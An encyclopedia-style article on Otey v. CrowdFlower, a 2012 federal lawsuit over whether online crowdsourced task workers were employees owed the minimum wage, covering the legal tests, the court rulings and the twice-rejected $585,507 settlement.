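# Otey v. CrowdFlower: the minimum-wage lawsuit over online task workers

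## The work, the workers and the law behind the suit

*Otey v. CrowdFlower* was a lawsuit over whether people who do small paid tasks online are employees with a right to the minimum wage. Christopher Otey, who lived in Astoria, Oregon, filed it in federal court in October 2012 against CrowdFlower, a San Francisco crowdsourcing company, which divided data jobs into small pieces and offered them online to a large and shifting group of people. CrowdFlower treated these workers as independent contractors, people in business for themselves whom minimum-wage law does not cover. Otey argued that they were employees under the federal Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), which then set a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Essif, in *The Sub-Subminimum Wage*, called it the first minimum-wage suit against a crowdsourcing company. The parties settled for $585,507, and no court decided whether the workers were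 employees.

### From a customer's project to a paid task

CrowdFlower worked mostly for large companies that wanted a lot of data work done quickly. In *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2013), Judge Jon S. Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the work as the "gathering, reviewing, and labeling of data" and said it took no special skill. The most common task was verifying business listings.

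Lukas Biewald, CrowdFlower's chief executive, described a job of this kind in a 2011 interview. The plaintiffs later quoted the interview in a complaint they filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2013). In his example, a company has a large directory of businesses and wants to know which addresses are still good before it sends salespeople to them. Biewald used convenience stores because they open and close all the time. CrowdFlower quotes the company a price for the finished job, say $1 million for a million addresses (Biewald made up the figures for illustration), and then breaks the job into steps, each of which costs more than the one before. One person looks for the store's website, and a second checks what the first found. If the store has no trace online, a third can telephone it, and if that fails, a fourth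 can visit the building.

The customer paid the quoted price regardless of what CrowdFlower spent on getting the answers. CrowdFlower therefore carried the risk that the labor would cost more than expected, and kept the difference when it cost less. The plaintiffs alleged that CrowdFlower could underbid and still profit because it paid its workers less than the legal minimum.

CrowdFlower reached workers through outside websites, which it called channels, that showed its tasks to their own users. It did business with 226 channels in 2013. Much of the work went through one of them, Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT), Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where Otey and the other plaintiffs found it. CrowdFlower called the people who did its tasks "contributors". The company said that it had no email addresses, postal addresses or telephone numbers for them and that the channels held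 any contact details that existed. This later made it hard to work out who should share in a settlement.

A handbook that CrowdFlower wrote for its channels in July 2012 sets out what happened next, with timings:

1. The contributor looks through the tasks available on the channel, which takes about a minute.
2. The contributor picks one, which takes another minute or two. From here on CrowdFlower and the channel track the work.
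3. In "training mode", for 10 to 15 minutes, the contributor reads the instructions and answers questions until the answers are good enough for CrowdFlower to trust the person's work.
4. In "work mode" the contributor does the task in earnest, for as long as he or she likes.
5. The task "converts" once the trusted answers add up to an amount shown at the top of the task.

CrowdFlower paid by the task. Only about half of the contributors received cash, and the rest earned things like credits for online games. The minimum wage is hourly, so comparing it with CrowdFlower's pay required knowing how long the tasks took. The plaintiffs alleged that CrowdFlower knew this, because it kept data on millions of completed tasks and could work out the average time for each kind.

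Biewald said in March 2010 that CrowdFlower had used more than 200,000 workers in the United States over the preceding year. In June 2011 he said that more than a million people had done tasks for it in total. About half of the workforce was in the United States.

### The parties and their claims

Otey did tasks for CrowdFlower in 2012 and possibly in late 2011. Three days before he sued, his lawyer wrote to the company demanding $280 in unpaid wages. The lawyer estimated that other Oregon workers had been underpaid by $7 an hour. At that rate, Otey's claim comes to about 40 hours of work.

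Mary Greth, of Milledgeville, Georgia, had worked for CrowdFlower longer, from about 2010 to 2012. She joined the case in April 2013, and in June the court allowed her to become a named plaintiff alongside Otey, so she too would represent the other workers. Nancy Miller opted in on August 1, 2013, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Otey et al v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al* (2014), she left decisions about the case, including any settlement, to Otey and Greth.

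Otey sued CrowdFlower and also personally sued the two men who had founded it in 2007, Biewald and Chris Van Pelt, the chief technology officer. The FLSA defines an employer broadly enough to include individuals as well as companies. The complaint alleged that Biewald and Van Pelt owned significant shares of the business, had the power to hire and fire, and decided how and how much the workers were paid. If a court had agreed, each founder would have been liable for the whole sum along with the company. All three defendants denied the allegations.

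The complaint made three claims:

- **The federal minimum wage.** CrowdFlower had paid less than the $7.25 an hour that the FLSA required. The plaintiffs asked for the shortfall and for the same amount again as "liquidated damages", which the FLSA provides for unless the employer acted in good faith and with reasonable grounds for thinking its conduct lawful.
- **The Oregon minimum wage.** Oregon set a higher rate than the federal one, and the plaintiffs said that CrowdFlower had paid less than that too.
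- **Oregon waiting-time penalties.** An Oregon employer that willfully fails to pay a departing worker everything it owes must go on paying for eight hours a day at the minimum wage until it settles up, for at most 30 days.

That last claim could be worth more than the wages. Thirty days of eight hours make 240 hours, which comes to $1,740 for one worker even at the lower federal rate. That is more than six times what Otey's lawyer had asked for him.

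### Who counts as an employee

All three claims depended on the workers being employees. But before doing any task, a contributor had to accept an agreement, published on CrowdFlower's website, which said that nothing in it created an employment relationship.

Under the FLSA, a clause like that does not decide the matter. The Supreme Court held in *Barrentine v. Arkansas-Best Freight System* (1981) that employees cannot waive their right to the pay the statute guarantees, by contract or in any other way, because a waiver would defeat the statute's purpose. Employers with more bargaining power could otherwise put a waiver in every contract, and the minimum wage would protect nobody. The same reasoning applies to the label "independent contractor", because an employer could get the effect of a waiver just by using the label if it were enough. Lawyers call it misclassification when a business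 treats workers as independent contractors although the law counts them as employees.

Courts look instead at how the work is done, using what they call the economic realities test. The US Labor Department, in *AI 2015 1* (2015) (the letters stand for "Administrator's Interpretation"), guidance that it has since withdrawn, described the test as asking whether a worker is economically dependent on the employer or in business for him or herself. For federal courts in California, the version that counted came from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in *Real v. Driscoll Strawberry Associates, Inc* (1979). It lists six factors:

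1. how far the alleged employer has the right to control the manner of the work;
2. whether the worker can make a profit or a loss depending on his or her own managerial skill;
3. whether the worker invests in equipment or materials, or hires helpers;
4. whether the work requires a special skill;
5. how permanent the working relationship is;
6. whether the work is an integral part of the alleged employer's business.

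No factor is decisive by itself, and a court has to weigh "the circumstances of the whole activity".

In *Real*, fifteen strawberry growers sued the companies for which they raised and picked berries. Their contracts repeatedly called them independent contractors, and the growers had thought of themselves that way, even claiming self-employed status on their tax returns. The Ninth Circuit held that neither the label nor the parties' intent could override the economic realities. The growers swore that a foreman told them when to fertilize and what hours to pick. They owned hoes, shovels and picking carts, while the companies supplied the land and the heavy machinery. Whether the growers made money seemed to depend less on their own judgment than on the companies' skill in developing good varieties and selling the fruit. The growers could hire helpers, which points toward independence, but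 the court said that this did not prevent a finding that they were employees.

Even so, the Ninth Circuit did not declare them employees. It overturned a ruling that had ended the case in the businesses' favor and returned the dispute for trial because the facts were still in question. The test tends to require a detailed record of how people do the work, so a case that settles before trial, as Otey's did, may never produce a ruling on whether the workers are employees.

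### Two kinds of group lawsuit in one

Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $280, so a case like this makes sense mainly if many workers sue together. American law allows this in two ways, and Otey used both.

The FLSA provides for a collective action, which a worker joins by filing a written consent with the court. Workers who don't file one stay outside the case and are unaffected by its outcome. Otey and Greth brought the federal claim as a collective action on behalf of contributors across the United States.

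Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure provides for class actions. Once a court certifies a class, the outcome binds every member who does not opt out. Otey brought the two state claims as a class action on behalf of everyone who had done CrowdFlower's tasks in Oregon during the six years before the suit.

This difference greatly affects how many people a case covers, because a class action includes people who never open the letter telling them about it, while a collective action does not. By the time of the final settlement, nearly three years after Otey sued, Miller was still the only worker besides the named plaintiffs who had opted in.

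A court also has to approve the group. For a collective action, federal courts in California mostly do this in two stages. The first is conditional certification, an early ruling, under a lenient standard, that the workers seem similar enough for the plaintiffs to tell them about the case and invite them to join. The second, stricter stage comes after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Otey's collective action passed the first stage in August 2013, and the parties settled before contesting the second. The court never certified the Oregon class. In July 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al*, approved a settlement that covered only the collective action. It left the Oregon class claims to be dismissed without prejudice, so other Oregon workers could still bring them again.

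### A separate clock for each worker

The opt-in rule also affects whether a worker has sued in time. Under the U.S. Code, a worker has two years to sue for unpaid minimum wages, or three if the employer's violation was willful. In an ordinary lawsuit, filing the complaint meets that deadline, but in a collective action it does so only for named plaintiffs whose written consent reaches the court the same day. Under the U.S. Code's *Determination of commencement of future actions* (2010), everyone else's case begins the day their own written consent is filed.

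Otey filed his consent with the original complaint, so his claim reached back at least to October 2010, well before he started working for CrowdFlower. Greth filed hers on April 26, 2013, so her claim reached back only to April 26, 2011. She had been working since about 2010 and stood to lose her claim for roughly her first year of work, unless she could prove that CrowdFlower had broken the law willfully, which would extend her claim by a year. The complaint alleged willfulness, and the extra year was one good reason to do so.

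A contributor who had never heard of the suit lost a month of possible back pay, starting with the oldest, for each month of delay. Otey asked for conditional certification on January 25, 2013, a date the parties recorded in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al*. The court granted it seven months later and ordered CrowdFlower to hand over contact details so that the plaintiffs could email the workers. Then settlement talks began, and in their *Stipulation re Continuance of Litigation Activities* the two sides asked to put off the notice for another thirty days from October 31, 2013. In 2015 the defendants told the court that the notice had still not gone out. Courts can pause the limitations period in the interest of fairness, a doctrine called equitable tolling, but a worker has to ask for it, and one who does not know about a case is unlikely to.

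### Timeline

Two court orders give the wrong year for the second rejection. In its October 2015 order in *Otey v. Crowdflower, Inc. et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dated the rejection December 2015, which was still two months away. The court's January 2016 order in the same case repeats the error. The parties' *Joint Stipulation for a 30-Day Extension of Time* gives the correct year, 2014.

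- **October 26, 2012:** Otey files the suit.
- **August 27, 2013:** The court conditionally certifies the collective action.
- **November 21, 2013:** The parties sign a first settlement.
- **April 15, 2014:** The court rejects it.
- **December 16, 2014:** The court rejects a second version.
- **July 2, 2015:** The court approves a third.
- **October 15, 2015:** The court refuses a set of changes to the approved settlement.
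- **January 26, 2016:** The court approves a revised set of changes.

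## Employees or contractors: the arguments and the rulings before settlement

Between March and October 2013, the court ruled on what evidence the two sides could demand from each other, whether the case could go ahead as a collective action, and whether CrowdFlower could end it by offering money to the two named plaintiffs. The workers won most of these rulings. None of the rulings decided whether the workers were employees, but both sides' filings from these disputes contain much of the evidence on that question.

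### The workers' case

The workers' best evidence was about supervision, and it came from CrowdFlower's own written policies, website and representatives' statements. Judge Tigar listed this evidence in August 2013, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California conditionally certified the collective action.

CrowdFlower gave contributors training and "task-specific instructions". It tracked each person by a contributor ID, gave the same task to several people to compare their results, and told contributors about their mistakes in real time. Contributors with weaker results got lower-paying tasks or lost access to some tasks. CrowdFlower had a commercial reason for these checks, since it charged customers more for more accurate work.

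Magistrate Judge Maria-Elena James, who handled the disputes over evidence, had described even closer control in an order for the district court on June 20. The plaintiffs had given her evidence that CrowdFlower's software led contributors through every step and required them to use its methods, and that the company controlled the pace. It could also warn, flag or ban people over their accuracy. James said she was not weighing this evidence. CrowdFlower's own website said it distributed small tasks to many people "assembly-line fashion", as the law firm Hinshaw noted in *Crowdsourced Workers* (2013).

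The contributors who received cash made about $1 to $2 an hour. Biewald had given a figure of $2 to $3 in a March 2010 interview, which the plaintiffs cited in their June 2013 complaint. Otey and Greth believed that they had earned less than that. Even $3 is less than half of the federal minimum, and Oregon's minimum in 2012 was $8.80. CrowdFlower paid some people in game credits instead. Biewald told BBC News in October 2010 that "we almost trick the game players into doing something useful", and gave the example of ten minutes of real work for "a virtual tractor".

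### CrowdFlower's case

Soon after Otey sued, Biewald told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that CrowdFlower was "definitely not an employer in the legal sense". He did not think anyone could even count the hours, saying "these people aren't on the clock." CrowdFlower argued in court that it did not control whether, when, where, why or how contributors did tasks, and that they could abandon a task after starting it. The Nation's *Is Crowdsourcing Bad for Workers?* quoted Julie Crabill, a CrowdFlower spokesperson, as saying that contributors could also work for anyone else they liked.

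CrowdFlower's contract also disclaimed any employment relationship, but this was one of the company's weaker arguments because such a label cannot override how people actually work.

CrowdFlower put more effort into showing that contributors differed from one another. Tasks varied in length and difficulty, pay varied in kind and amount, and people used different methods and took different amounts of time. The company said that calculating what it owed would therefore require separate proof for each person. It added that Otey and Greth had worked only through AMT and could not speak for people on other channels. CrowdFlower did not control which of its tasks those websites offered or how they rewarded people. Most of this was an argument against hearing the workers' claims together, and it would not show that any one of them was a contractor.

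CrowdFlower also argued that people could do the vast majority of its tasks in one or two minutes or less, and that such amounts of time were "de minimis", too small for the law to count. It said that some minutes were not work, including those spent switching on a computer, logging in to a channel, looking through the tasks, and opening and closing them. If a contributor spends three minutes finding a task and six minutes doing it, counting the search lowers the hourly rate by a third. CrowdFlower also alleged that, if Otey and Greth were employees, it had paid them at least the minimum wage for all the time they "actually worked".

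Finally, CrowdFlower said people did some tasks out of personal interest and that this work was "completely voluntary in nature". Catherine Ruckelshaus of the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, told Essif that the worker's intent was irrelevant. *Real*, the strawberry growers' case, supports this because the growers' own view of their status did not decide the case.

### The six factors applied

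No judge applied the Ninth Circuit's six factors to CrowdFlower's contributors. Based on the evidence in the court papers, four of the factors seem to favor the workers and one favors the company. The two sides disagreed most about the remaining one, control.

**Control.** CrowdFlower controlled how contributors did a task, but not when or whether they did one. The strawberry growers in *Real* said a foreman told them what hours to pick, whereas nobody told Otey when to work. But this factor concerns the manner of the work, and CrowdFlower's instructions and checks left contributors little to decide. A court would have had to choose how much weight to give their freedom to log off. I expect this factor would have favored the workers, though only slightly.

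**Profit or loss through managerial skill.** CrowdFlower said that contributors made their own choices about profit and loss. They could earn more by working faster, but so can employees on piece rates, and speed is not managerial skill. Choosing tasks well is closer to it. An anonymous commenter on Mission Local's report claimed to make $10 to $12 an hour or more from online tasks by avoiding people who underpaid. Another said that most workers learned within a week to leave CrowdFlower's tasks for better ones. If they were right, workers profited by leaving CrowdFlower, which does little to support the company's argument.

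Contributors supplied their own computers and internet connections, and CrowdFlower supplied the software that divided up the work, guided people through it and checked the results. The growers in *Real* similarly supplied their own hoes and carts. The investment factor therefore favors the workers, but less clearly than in *Real*, because a computer costs more than a hoe.

**Skill.** Biewald himself had said that the work took no special skill, so this factor favors the workers.

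**Permanence** was CrowdFlower's strongest factor, because a task could last a minute and workers didn't have to come back for another. The company said it had reliable evidence that Otey had done tasks for "hundreds of other Requesters", AMT's name for the people and businesses that post tasks. Greth had a stronger argument than Otey on this factor because she had worked for CrowdFlower for about two years.

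The integral-work factor generally favors the workers, because CrowdFlower sold customers the results of the tasks and would have had little to sell without contributors. CrowdFlower said it got no benefit from some of the work, including tasks that customers posted themselves on its do-it-yourself platform, but that would be an exception only for those tasks.

In 2011, before the suit, Wolfson and Lease considered similar factors for AMT workers in general in *Look Before You Leap* and thought a court was unlikely to call them employees. They reasoned that requesters could not exert much control, that the workers used their own equipment, and that the jobs were short and paid by the piece. They also reported the contrary view of Alek Felstiner, a lawyer who had argued that people who repeatedly work for the same requester may be more like employees. The points about equipment, job length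 and piece pay also apply to CrowdFlower. The point about control fits it badly, because CrowdFlower trained, tracked and ranked the people who did its tasks, while Wolfson and Lease had in mind requesters who were mostly hands-off.

### The fight over evidence

CrowdFlower first asked the court to split the case and decide whether it was Otey's employer before anything else. By March 2013 the plaintiffs had sent it 203 requests to admit facts and 139 requests for documents. Magistrate Judge James excused CrowdFlower from answering the remaining requests until the district court ruled on the split.

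On May 8, the court refused to split the case, a step that might have led to an early ruling on whether Otey was an employee. Workers who had not yet joined could have lost some of their back pay because of the delay, but the two sides agreed to keep the limitations period paused for them while CrowdFlower prepared its response on certification. The district court approved the agreement on May 22.

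CrowdFlower also asked Otey to admit or deny eight statements about his work for others and what he earned from it. He refused, and CrowdFlower then asked for two more hours to question him in person. James had held on April 11 that other sources of income were irrelevant to whether a worker is an employee, and in June she rejected both requests for the same reason. She ruled on the extra questioning in a June 24 order for the district court.

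CrowdFlower's argument has some merit. The economic realities test is about whether a worker depends on the business, and people who work for hundreds of others seem to depend less on any one of them. Otey's lawyers had told Mission Local that crowdsourced work was his only source of income, but that included all his online task work, and the suit was about his relationship with CrowdFlower. Still, working for other businesses does not by itself rule out employment, since a person with two part-time jobs can be an employee in both.

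CrowdFlower asked Judge Tigar to overrule James, citing *Real* and *Donovan v. Sureway Cleaners*, a 1981 case in which the Ninth Circuit noted that independent contractors typically offer their services to different employers. Tigar refused on July 8. He could overrule her only if she had been clearly wrong or had misapplied the law. He reasoned that the amount, kind and duration of Otey's work for CrowdFlower would show whether Otey had been able to work for others. CrowdFlower also already had its evidence about the hundreds of other requesters, and it had not explained why it needed Otey's earnings as well. The ruling limited what CrowdFlower could demand from Otey, but the company could still argue that the relationship was too brief and loose to be employment.

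In the same order, Tigar upheld James's decision to let the plaintiffs obtain evidence about all of CrowdFlower's channels. The company had wanted to limit its answers to AMT.

### Conditional certification

On August 27 Tigar conditionally certified the collective action. At this first stage the plaintiffs needed "little more than substantial allegations", backed by some evidence, that a single decision, policy or plan had harmed them all. Since they alleged misclassification, they also had to show that the workers had similar duties. Tigar found that they met both requirements, because contributors worked under the same agreement and did simple, repetitive tasks, and CrowdFlower managed and supervised their work and paid them less than the minimum wage.

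Tigar left CrowdFlower's de minimis defense and its objections about the differences between tasks, workers and channels for the second stage. The company argued that the parties had already exchanged enough evidence for a stricter standard. Tigar disagreed, mainly because their disputes had delayed the exchange. CrowdFlower also pointed out that only one person had opted in. Tigar said this did not matter yet, because the plaintiffs had shown the workers were similar enough.

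The group covered everyone who had done CrowdFlower's tasks in the United States during the three years before the notice went out, and they would have 90 days to join. Tigar approved notice by email and ordered CrowdFlower to post it on its website and on the ten channels that brought in the most work. CrowdFlower's contracts entitled it to get the workers' contact details from its channels, so Tigar gave it 45 days to produce them.

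Certification was not a finding that the workers were employees, though some of Tigar's wording could give that impression. He wrote that the evidence "shows" that CrowdFlower supervised the workers and underpaid them. CrowdFlower accepted the certification but asked for permission to challenge two factual sentences in the order. The district court refused on September 17 because changing the sentences would not have changed the result. Tigar explained that he had decided only whether there was enough evidence to send out the notice, and that both sides could present a full record later.

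The Ninth Circuit has since changed the second stage in a way that would probably have helped the workers. When Tigar ruled, courts in the circuit generally looked at how far the workers' circumstances differed, which defenses applied to each worker and whether a joint case would be fair. In *Campbell v. City of Los Angeles* (2018), a case about police overtime, the Ninth Circuit rejected that approach. Workers can now proceed together if they share an issue of law or fact that matters to the outcome of their claims, even if they differ in other ways. CrowdFlower's contributors seem to have shared such an issue, namely whether its system of instructions and checks made them employees. In *Harrington v. Cracker Barrel* (2025), the Ninth Circuit kept the two-stage procedure, although some other appeals courts had dropped the lenient first stage.

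### The offers to Otey and Greth

While the certification request was pending, CrowdFlower tried to end the case by offering Otey $2,148 and Greth $15,000 for their individual claims. It made the offers on July 16, 2013, under Rule 68 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a defendant offer to have the court enter judgment against it for a stated amount. Although the offers were open until July 30, CrowdFlower moved to dismiss the case three days after making them, based on the date in Staffing Industry Analysts' *CrowdFlower seeks to dismiss misclassification suit* (2013). Both plaintiffs rejected the offers.

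CrowdFlower argued as follows:

1. The offers were worth more than Otey and Greth could win on their federal claims.
2. The two therefore had nothing left to sue over, and their federal claims were moot.
3. People without live claims of their own could not represent other workers, so the collective action had to end too.
4. That left only the Oregon claims, which were too small to be in federal court by themselves.

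CrowdFlower argued that Miller, who joined on August 1, was two days too late to save the case. If the argument had worked, the company could have ended a nationwide suit by offering $17,148, without having to pay it, because neither plaintiff had accepted.

The plan had some legal basis. In April 2013 the Supreme Court had held in *Genesis Healthcare v. Symczyk* that an FLSA collective action ends if the only plaintiff's claim becomes moot before anyone else joins. But the Court had assumed, without deciding, that an unaccepted offer could make a claim moot.

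Otey and Greth replied that the offers left out Oregon's waiting-time penalties. This seems right for Otey. The maximum penalty at Oregon's 2012 minimum wage was $2,112. Adding the $280 in wages that his lawyer had demanded brings the total to $2,392, more than CrowdFlower had offered him. The argument didn't help Greth, who had no Oregon claim.

Tigar did not have to decide this, because on October 4, after both sides had finished their written arguments, the Ninth Circuit ruled on the effect of unaccepted Rule 68 offers. It held in *Diaz v. First American Home Buyers Protection Corp.* that such an offer does not make a claim moot, even if it would have covered the claim in full. A plaintiff who rejects the offer has not received the money, and the court can still award it. Tigar applied *Diaz* on October 22 and refused to dismiss the case.

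The Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), so an offer like the ones CrowdFlower made would now fail anywhere in the country. The Court did not decide what would happen if a defendant deposited the full amount in an account payable to the plaintiff and the trial court then entered judgment for that amount.

### The ruling on CrowdFlower's defenses

On the same day, Tigar ruled on eighteen of CrowdFlower's affirmative defenses, which are grounds for defeating a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything required. He struck fifteen but allowed the company to plead eight of those again if it found facts to support them.

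CrowdFlower could still argue that it had no control over contributors and did not employ them, even though Tigar struck this defense, its central argument, for good. He struck it because it was a denial of the plaintiffs' claim and did not belong on the list of defenses. Otey and Greth still had to prove that they were employees. The defense that contributors' contracts with AMT barred their claims failed because workers cannot sign away their rights under the FLSA.

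The good-faith defense could have saved CrowdFlower from paying double. The company said that it honestly and reasonably believed contributors were not employees, and that every other web-based company using crowd labor had the same business model. Tigar found that it had not explained why the belief was reasonable. He added that an illegal practice does not become reasonable because a whole industry follows it. He let CrowdFlower try again with more facts. In November 2010 Biewald had said that "the law is not equipped to deal with what we are doing". The plaintiffs quoted this to show that CrowdFlower knew it was breaking the law, but it could also suggest that he sincerely thought the law did not fit the company's business.

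Tigar struck the de minimis defense too, again with permission to replead. The doctrine covers a few seconds or minutes "beyond the scheduled working hours", such as time an employee spends changing clothes before a shift. CrowdFlower had given no facts to suggest that the workers' time was of that kind, and the one- and two-minute tasks were the job itself. If an employer could ignore each task as too short to count, it could avoid the minimum wage by cutting the work into small enough pieces.

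Three defenses survived. The important one concerned the minutes contributors spent logging in and opening tasks. Whether those minutes counted as work depended on facts the court did not yet have. According to Overtime Law Blog, the Ninth Circuit held in a later case that the time call-center workers spent starting their computers was compensable because they could not take calls without them. CrowdFlower contributors also needed a working computer, but they owned theirs and could use it for other things, so the comparison is stronger for opening a task than for turning on the computer.

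By the time of this ruling, the case was already moving toward settlement. In September, the district court had agreed to pause the litigation for mediation on October 18 and 19.

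## How the $585,507 settlement was rejected, rewritten and approved

CrowdFlower agreed in November 2013 to pay $585,507 to end the case. That total never changed, but the final division of the money was very different from the first. The first deal would have given about three quarters to the plaintiffs' lawyers and nothing to almost all of the workers. Judge Tigar rejected that deal and then a second one. The version he approved in July 2015 gave the lawyers about a third, including their costs, and set aside about half for nearly 20,000 workers.

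### The first deal

The two sides reached a tentative agreement at their October mediation and signed a full one on November 21, 2013. It divided the money as follows:

- $435,000 for the plaintiffs' lawyers, to cover fees and costs;
- $25,000 for Greth and $13,700 for Otey;
- up to $111,807 for the 100 contributors who had earned the most from CrowdFlower's tasks on AMT between 2010 and 2013.

The 100 workers would have received an average of about $1,100, but only if they sent in a claim form. If claims came to less than half of the $111,807, the workers who filed them would get larger payments to bring the total up to half. The parties did not tell the court whether CrowdFlower would keep the other half.

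CrowdFlower also promised to stop offering its customers' tasks on AMT for ten years, or until AMT materially changed its business practices. In return, the workers would give up legal claims against the company, a provision called the release.

The plaintiffs asked for approval in January 2014, and CrowdFlower did not object. They argued that the case was complex and expensive, that they might lose at trial, and that CrowdFlower might be unable to pay even if they won. They also said that the 100 would recover about half of their unpaid minimum wages. They estimated that these workers had earned $2.50 an hour, $4.75 below the federal minimum. Tigar took them to mean that the settlement would add $2.50 for each hour, or 52.6% of the shortfall. That figure leaves out liquidated damages, which could have doubled what CrowdFlower owed and so reduced the share recovered to about a quarter.

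### Why the deal needed a judge's approval

Workers cannot waive the minimum wage, but a private settlement could easily become a way around that rule. In *Lynn's Food Stores v. United States* (1982), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Southeast, therefore required either the Secretary of Labor or a district court to supervise FLSA settlements. A court can approve a settlement if it is "a fair and reasonable resolution of a bona fide dispute". The Ninth Circuit had not set a test, so Tigar followed *Lynn's Food*, as most courts in the circuit did.

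To decide whether a settlement was fair, the judge used the factors that courts apply to class action settlements, including the strength of the plaintiffs' case, the risk and cost of continuing the lawsuit, the amount offered, and how much evidence the two sides had exchanged. He could accept or refuse a deal but not rewrite one, so the parties had to renegotiate each time he objected.

### The first rejection

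Tigar canceled a hearing set for March 6 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California because he thought the written arguments were enough. On April 15, 2014, he refused to approve the settlement. He said the parties' reasons gave it some support, but he found problems with nearly every part of it.

The plaintiffs had earlier put the number of workers in the millions, and the deal paid about a hundred. According to the parties, these were the only people whom CrowdFlower could reasonably identify, whose claims were not too small to count, or who might plausibly be employees. Tigar was not satisfied with any of these explanations:

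- The plaintiffs had previously told him that CrowdFlower had a contractual right to get workers' contact details from its channels. They did not say what had changed.
- The de minimis rule is about the practical difficulty of recording small amounts of time, and courts also consider how large a claim is in total. The parties had not shown that everyone below the top 100 had a claim too small to count.
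- The parties had not explained why the top 100 might be employees when the 101st earner, "or, for that matter, the 100,001st", was not.

The last explanation seems especially weak. How much someone worked could affect how permanent the relationship was, but all contributors worked under the same agreement, and CrowdFlower's instructions and checks applied to more than its top earners.

Tigar also wanted to know whether the plaintiffs had told the workers about the case, as he had ordered in August 2013. They had not. The *Stipulation re Continuance of Litigation Activities* allowed them to wait past November 30 only if the parties asked for approval of a settlement by then, and the parties missed that date by almost two months. Tigar cited a Florida case in which a court had rejected a settlement because the plaintiffs had not notified many of the workers. That court had said that fewer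 claimants would let the named plaintiffs "keep a bigger piece of the pie for themselves".

The excluded workers could still sue, so the settlement was less useful for ending the dispute. But their time to sue might run out, and they would have trouble finding a lawyer once the people with the largest claims had settled.

The plaintiffs called the ten-year ban on AMT postings an "incredibly valuable step". Tigar gave it no weight because CrowdFlower could move the tasks to its many other channels and had not promised to pay anyone the minimum wage.

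He also objected to the releases. The release for ordinary workers, which the parties described as limited, covered every wage claim under federal or state law that the plaintiffs had raised or could have raised. Otey and Greth would have given up any claim connected with their employment, including ones they did not know about. The deal would also have released the Oregon class claims, although the court had never certified that class. The proposed notice did not let Oregon workers opt out or tell them how to object.

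### The fee dispute

Tigar checked the $435,000 in two ways. He started with the "lodestar", the number of hours the lawyers worked multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. Three law firms listed about 2,470 hours, at rates from $125 for a paralegal to $700 for the most expensive lawyer, for a total of $1,205,455.40. They asked for 31.9% of that without explaining the figure, which matches the $435,000 minus about $50,000 in costs. The lawyers had submitted no evidence for their rates and no itemized records of their hours, so Tigar could not tell whether either was reasonable.

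Tigar then compared the lawyers' fee with the whole settlement. The parties had presented the lawyers' money and the workers' money as separate payments, but he treated them as one fund because CrowdFlower was paying both. The lawyers wanted 74.3% of that fund, well above the 25% that courts in the Ninth Circuit use as a benchmark.

The lawyers had a reasonable argument for a high fee. The FLSA requires employers to pay the lawyers of workers who win, which makes small claims like Otey's worth bringing, and these lawyers were asking for much less than their usual rates. But the fee also depends on the result, and only about a hundred people out of millions stood to gain.

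Otey and Greth's payments each included $10,000 for representing the others. Tigar accepted that they had taken a risk by rejecting CrowdFlower's individual offers and had spent time on depositions and the mediation. But he could not judge whether $10,000 was fair, because the parties had not said how much each of the other workers would get.

### The second rejection

Tigar gave the parties 90 days to try again. In July 2014 they told the district court they were still negotiating, and he extended the deadline to August 11. He rejected the second version on December 16, 2014.

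By then the lawyers had reduced their fee to $146,377, or 25% of the total, and Tigar found it reasonable. He also approved $6,000 for Otey and $5,000 for Greth. The deal no longer included the AMT ban, although the plaintiffs still said in their motion that it would give online workers "immediate protection". They later explained they had left the phrase in by mistake.

According to the July 2015 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Tigar had these remaining objections:

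- The parties had not adequately explained why only AMT workers could take part.
- They had given no admissible evidence that CrowdFlower would be unable to pay a large judgment.
- A reversion clause would have let unclaimed money go back to CrowdFlower.
- The releases were still too broad.
- The lawyers wanted $52,000 for costs but had reported only $50,457.34.

The July order once misdates this rejection to December 2015, as the two later orders do.

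The reversion clause mattered most to the workers. Under it, CrowdFlower would have saved money whenever someone didn't file a claim, and many people would not bother to claim a few dollars. In February 2015 the parties told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that they had agreed to remove the clause but were still discussing what to do with unclaimed funds. On April 1 they told the court that they had a revised deal, and the plaintiffs filed it a week later.

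### The deal the court approved

Tigar approved the third version on July 2, 2015. It covered people who had done tasks that CrowdFlower managed for its customers on AMT, had used an internet address in the United States or its territories, and had earned at least $5. CrowdFlower estimated that 19,992 people met these conditions.

| | First deal, November 2013 | Approved deal, July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
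| Total | $585,507 | $585,507 |
| Lawyers' fees and costs | $435,000 | $146,377 in fees and $50,457.34 in costs |
| Otey and Greth | $13,700 and $25,000 | $6,000 and $5,000 |
| Workers' fund | Up to $111,807 | An estimated $297,672.66 |
| Administration | None listed | Up to $70,000 |
| Getting names from AMT | None listed | $10,000 (calculated from the total) |
| Who could take part | The 100 highest earners on AMT, and Miller | An estimated 19,992 AMT workers |
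| How to take part | Send in a claim form | Cash a check |
| Unclaimed money | Unclear | None returns to CrowdFlower |
| Claims the workers gave up | All wage claims | FLSA claims only |
| AMT postings | Banned for ten years | No ban |

The rewritten deal cut the lawyers' share by about $238,000 and Otey and Greth's payments by $27,700. About $186,000 of that money went to the workers' fund, and the other $80,000 went to the cost of finding and paying the workers. The lawyers' final fee comes to about $59 for each hour they had listed for the first deal, which doesn't include their work on the case for well over a year afterward.

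Greth probably would have done better by accepting CrowdFlower's $15,000 offer in 2013. She could also receive a share of the workers' fund, but even the largest initial award, $3,230.49, would have brought her total to only $8,230.49. Otey's $6,000 was well above the $2,148 CrowdFlower had offered him. Both agreed not to work for CrowdFlower again.

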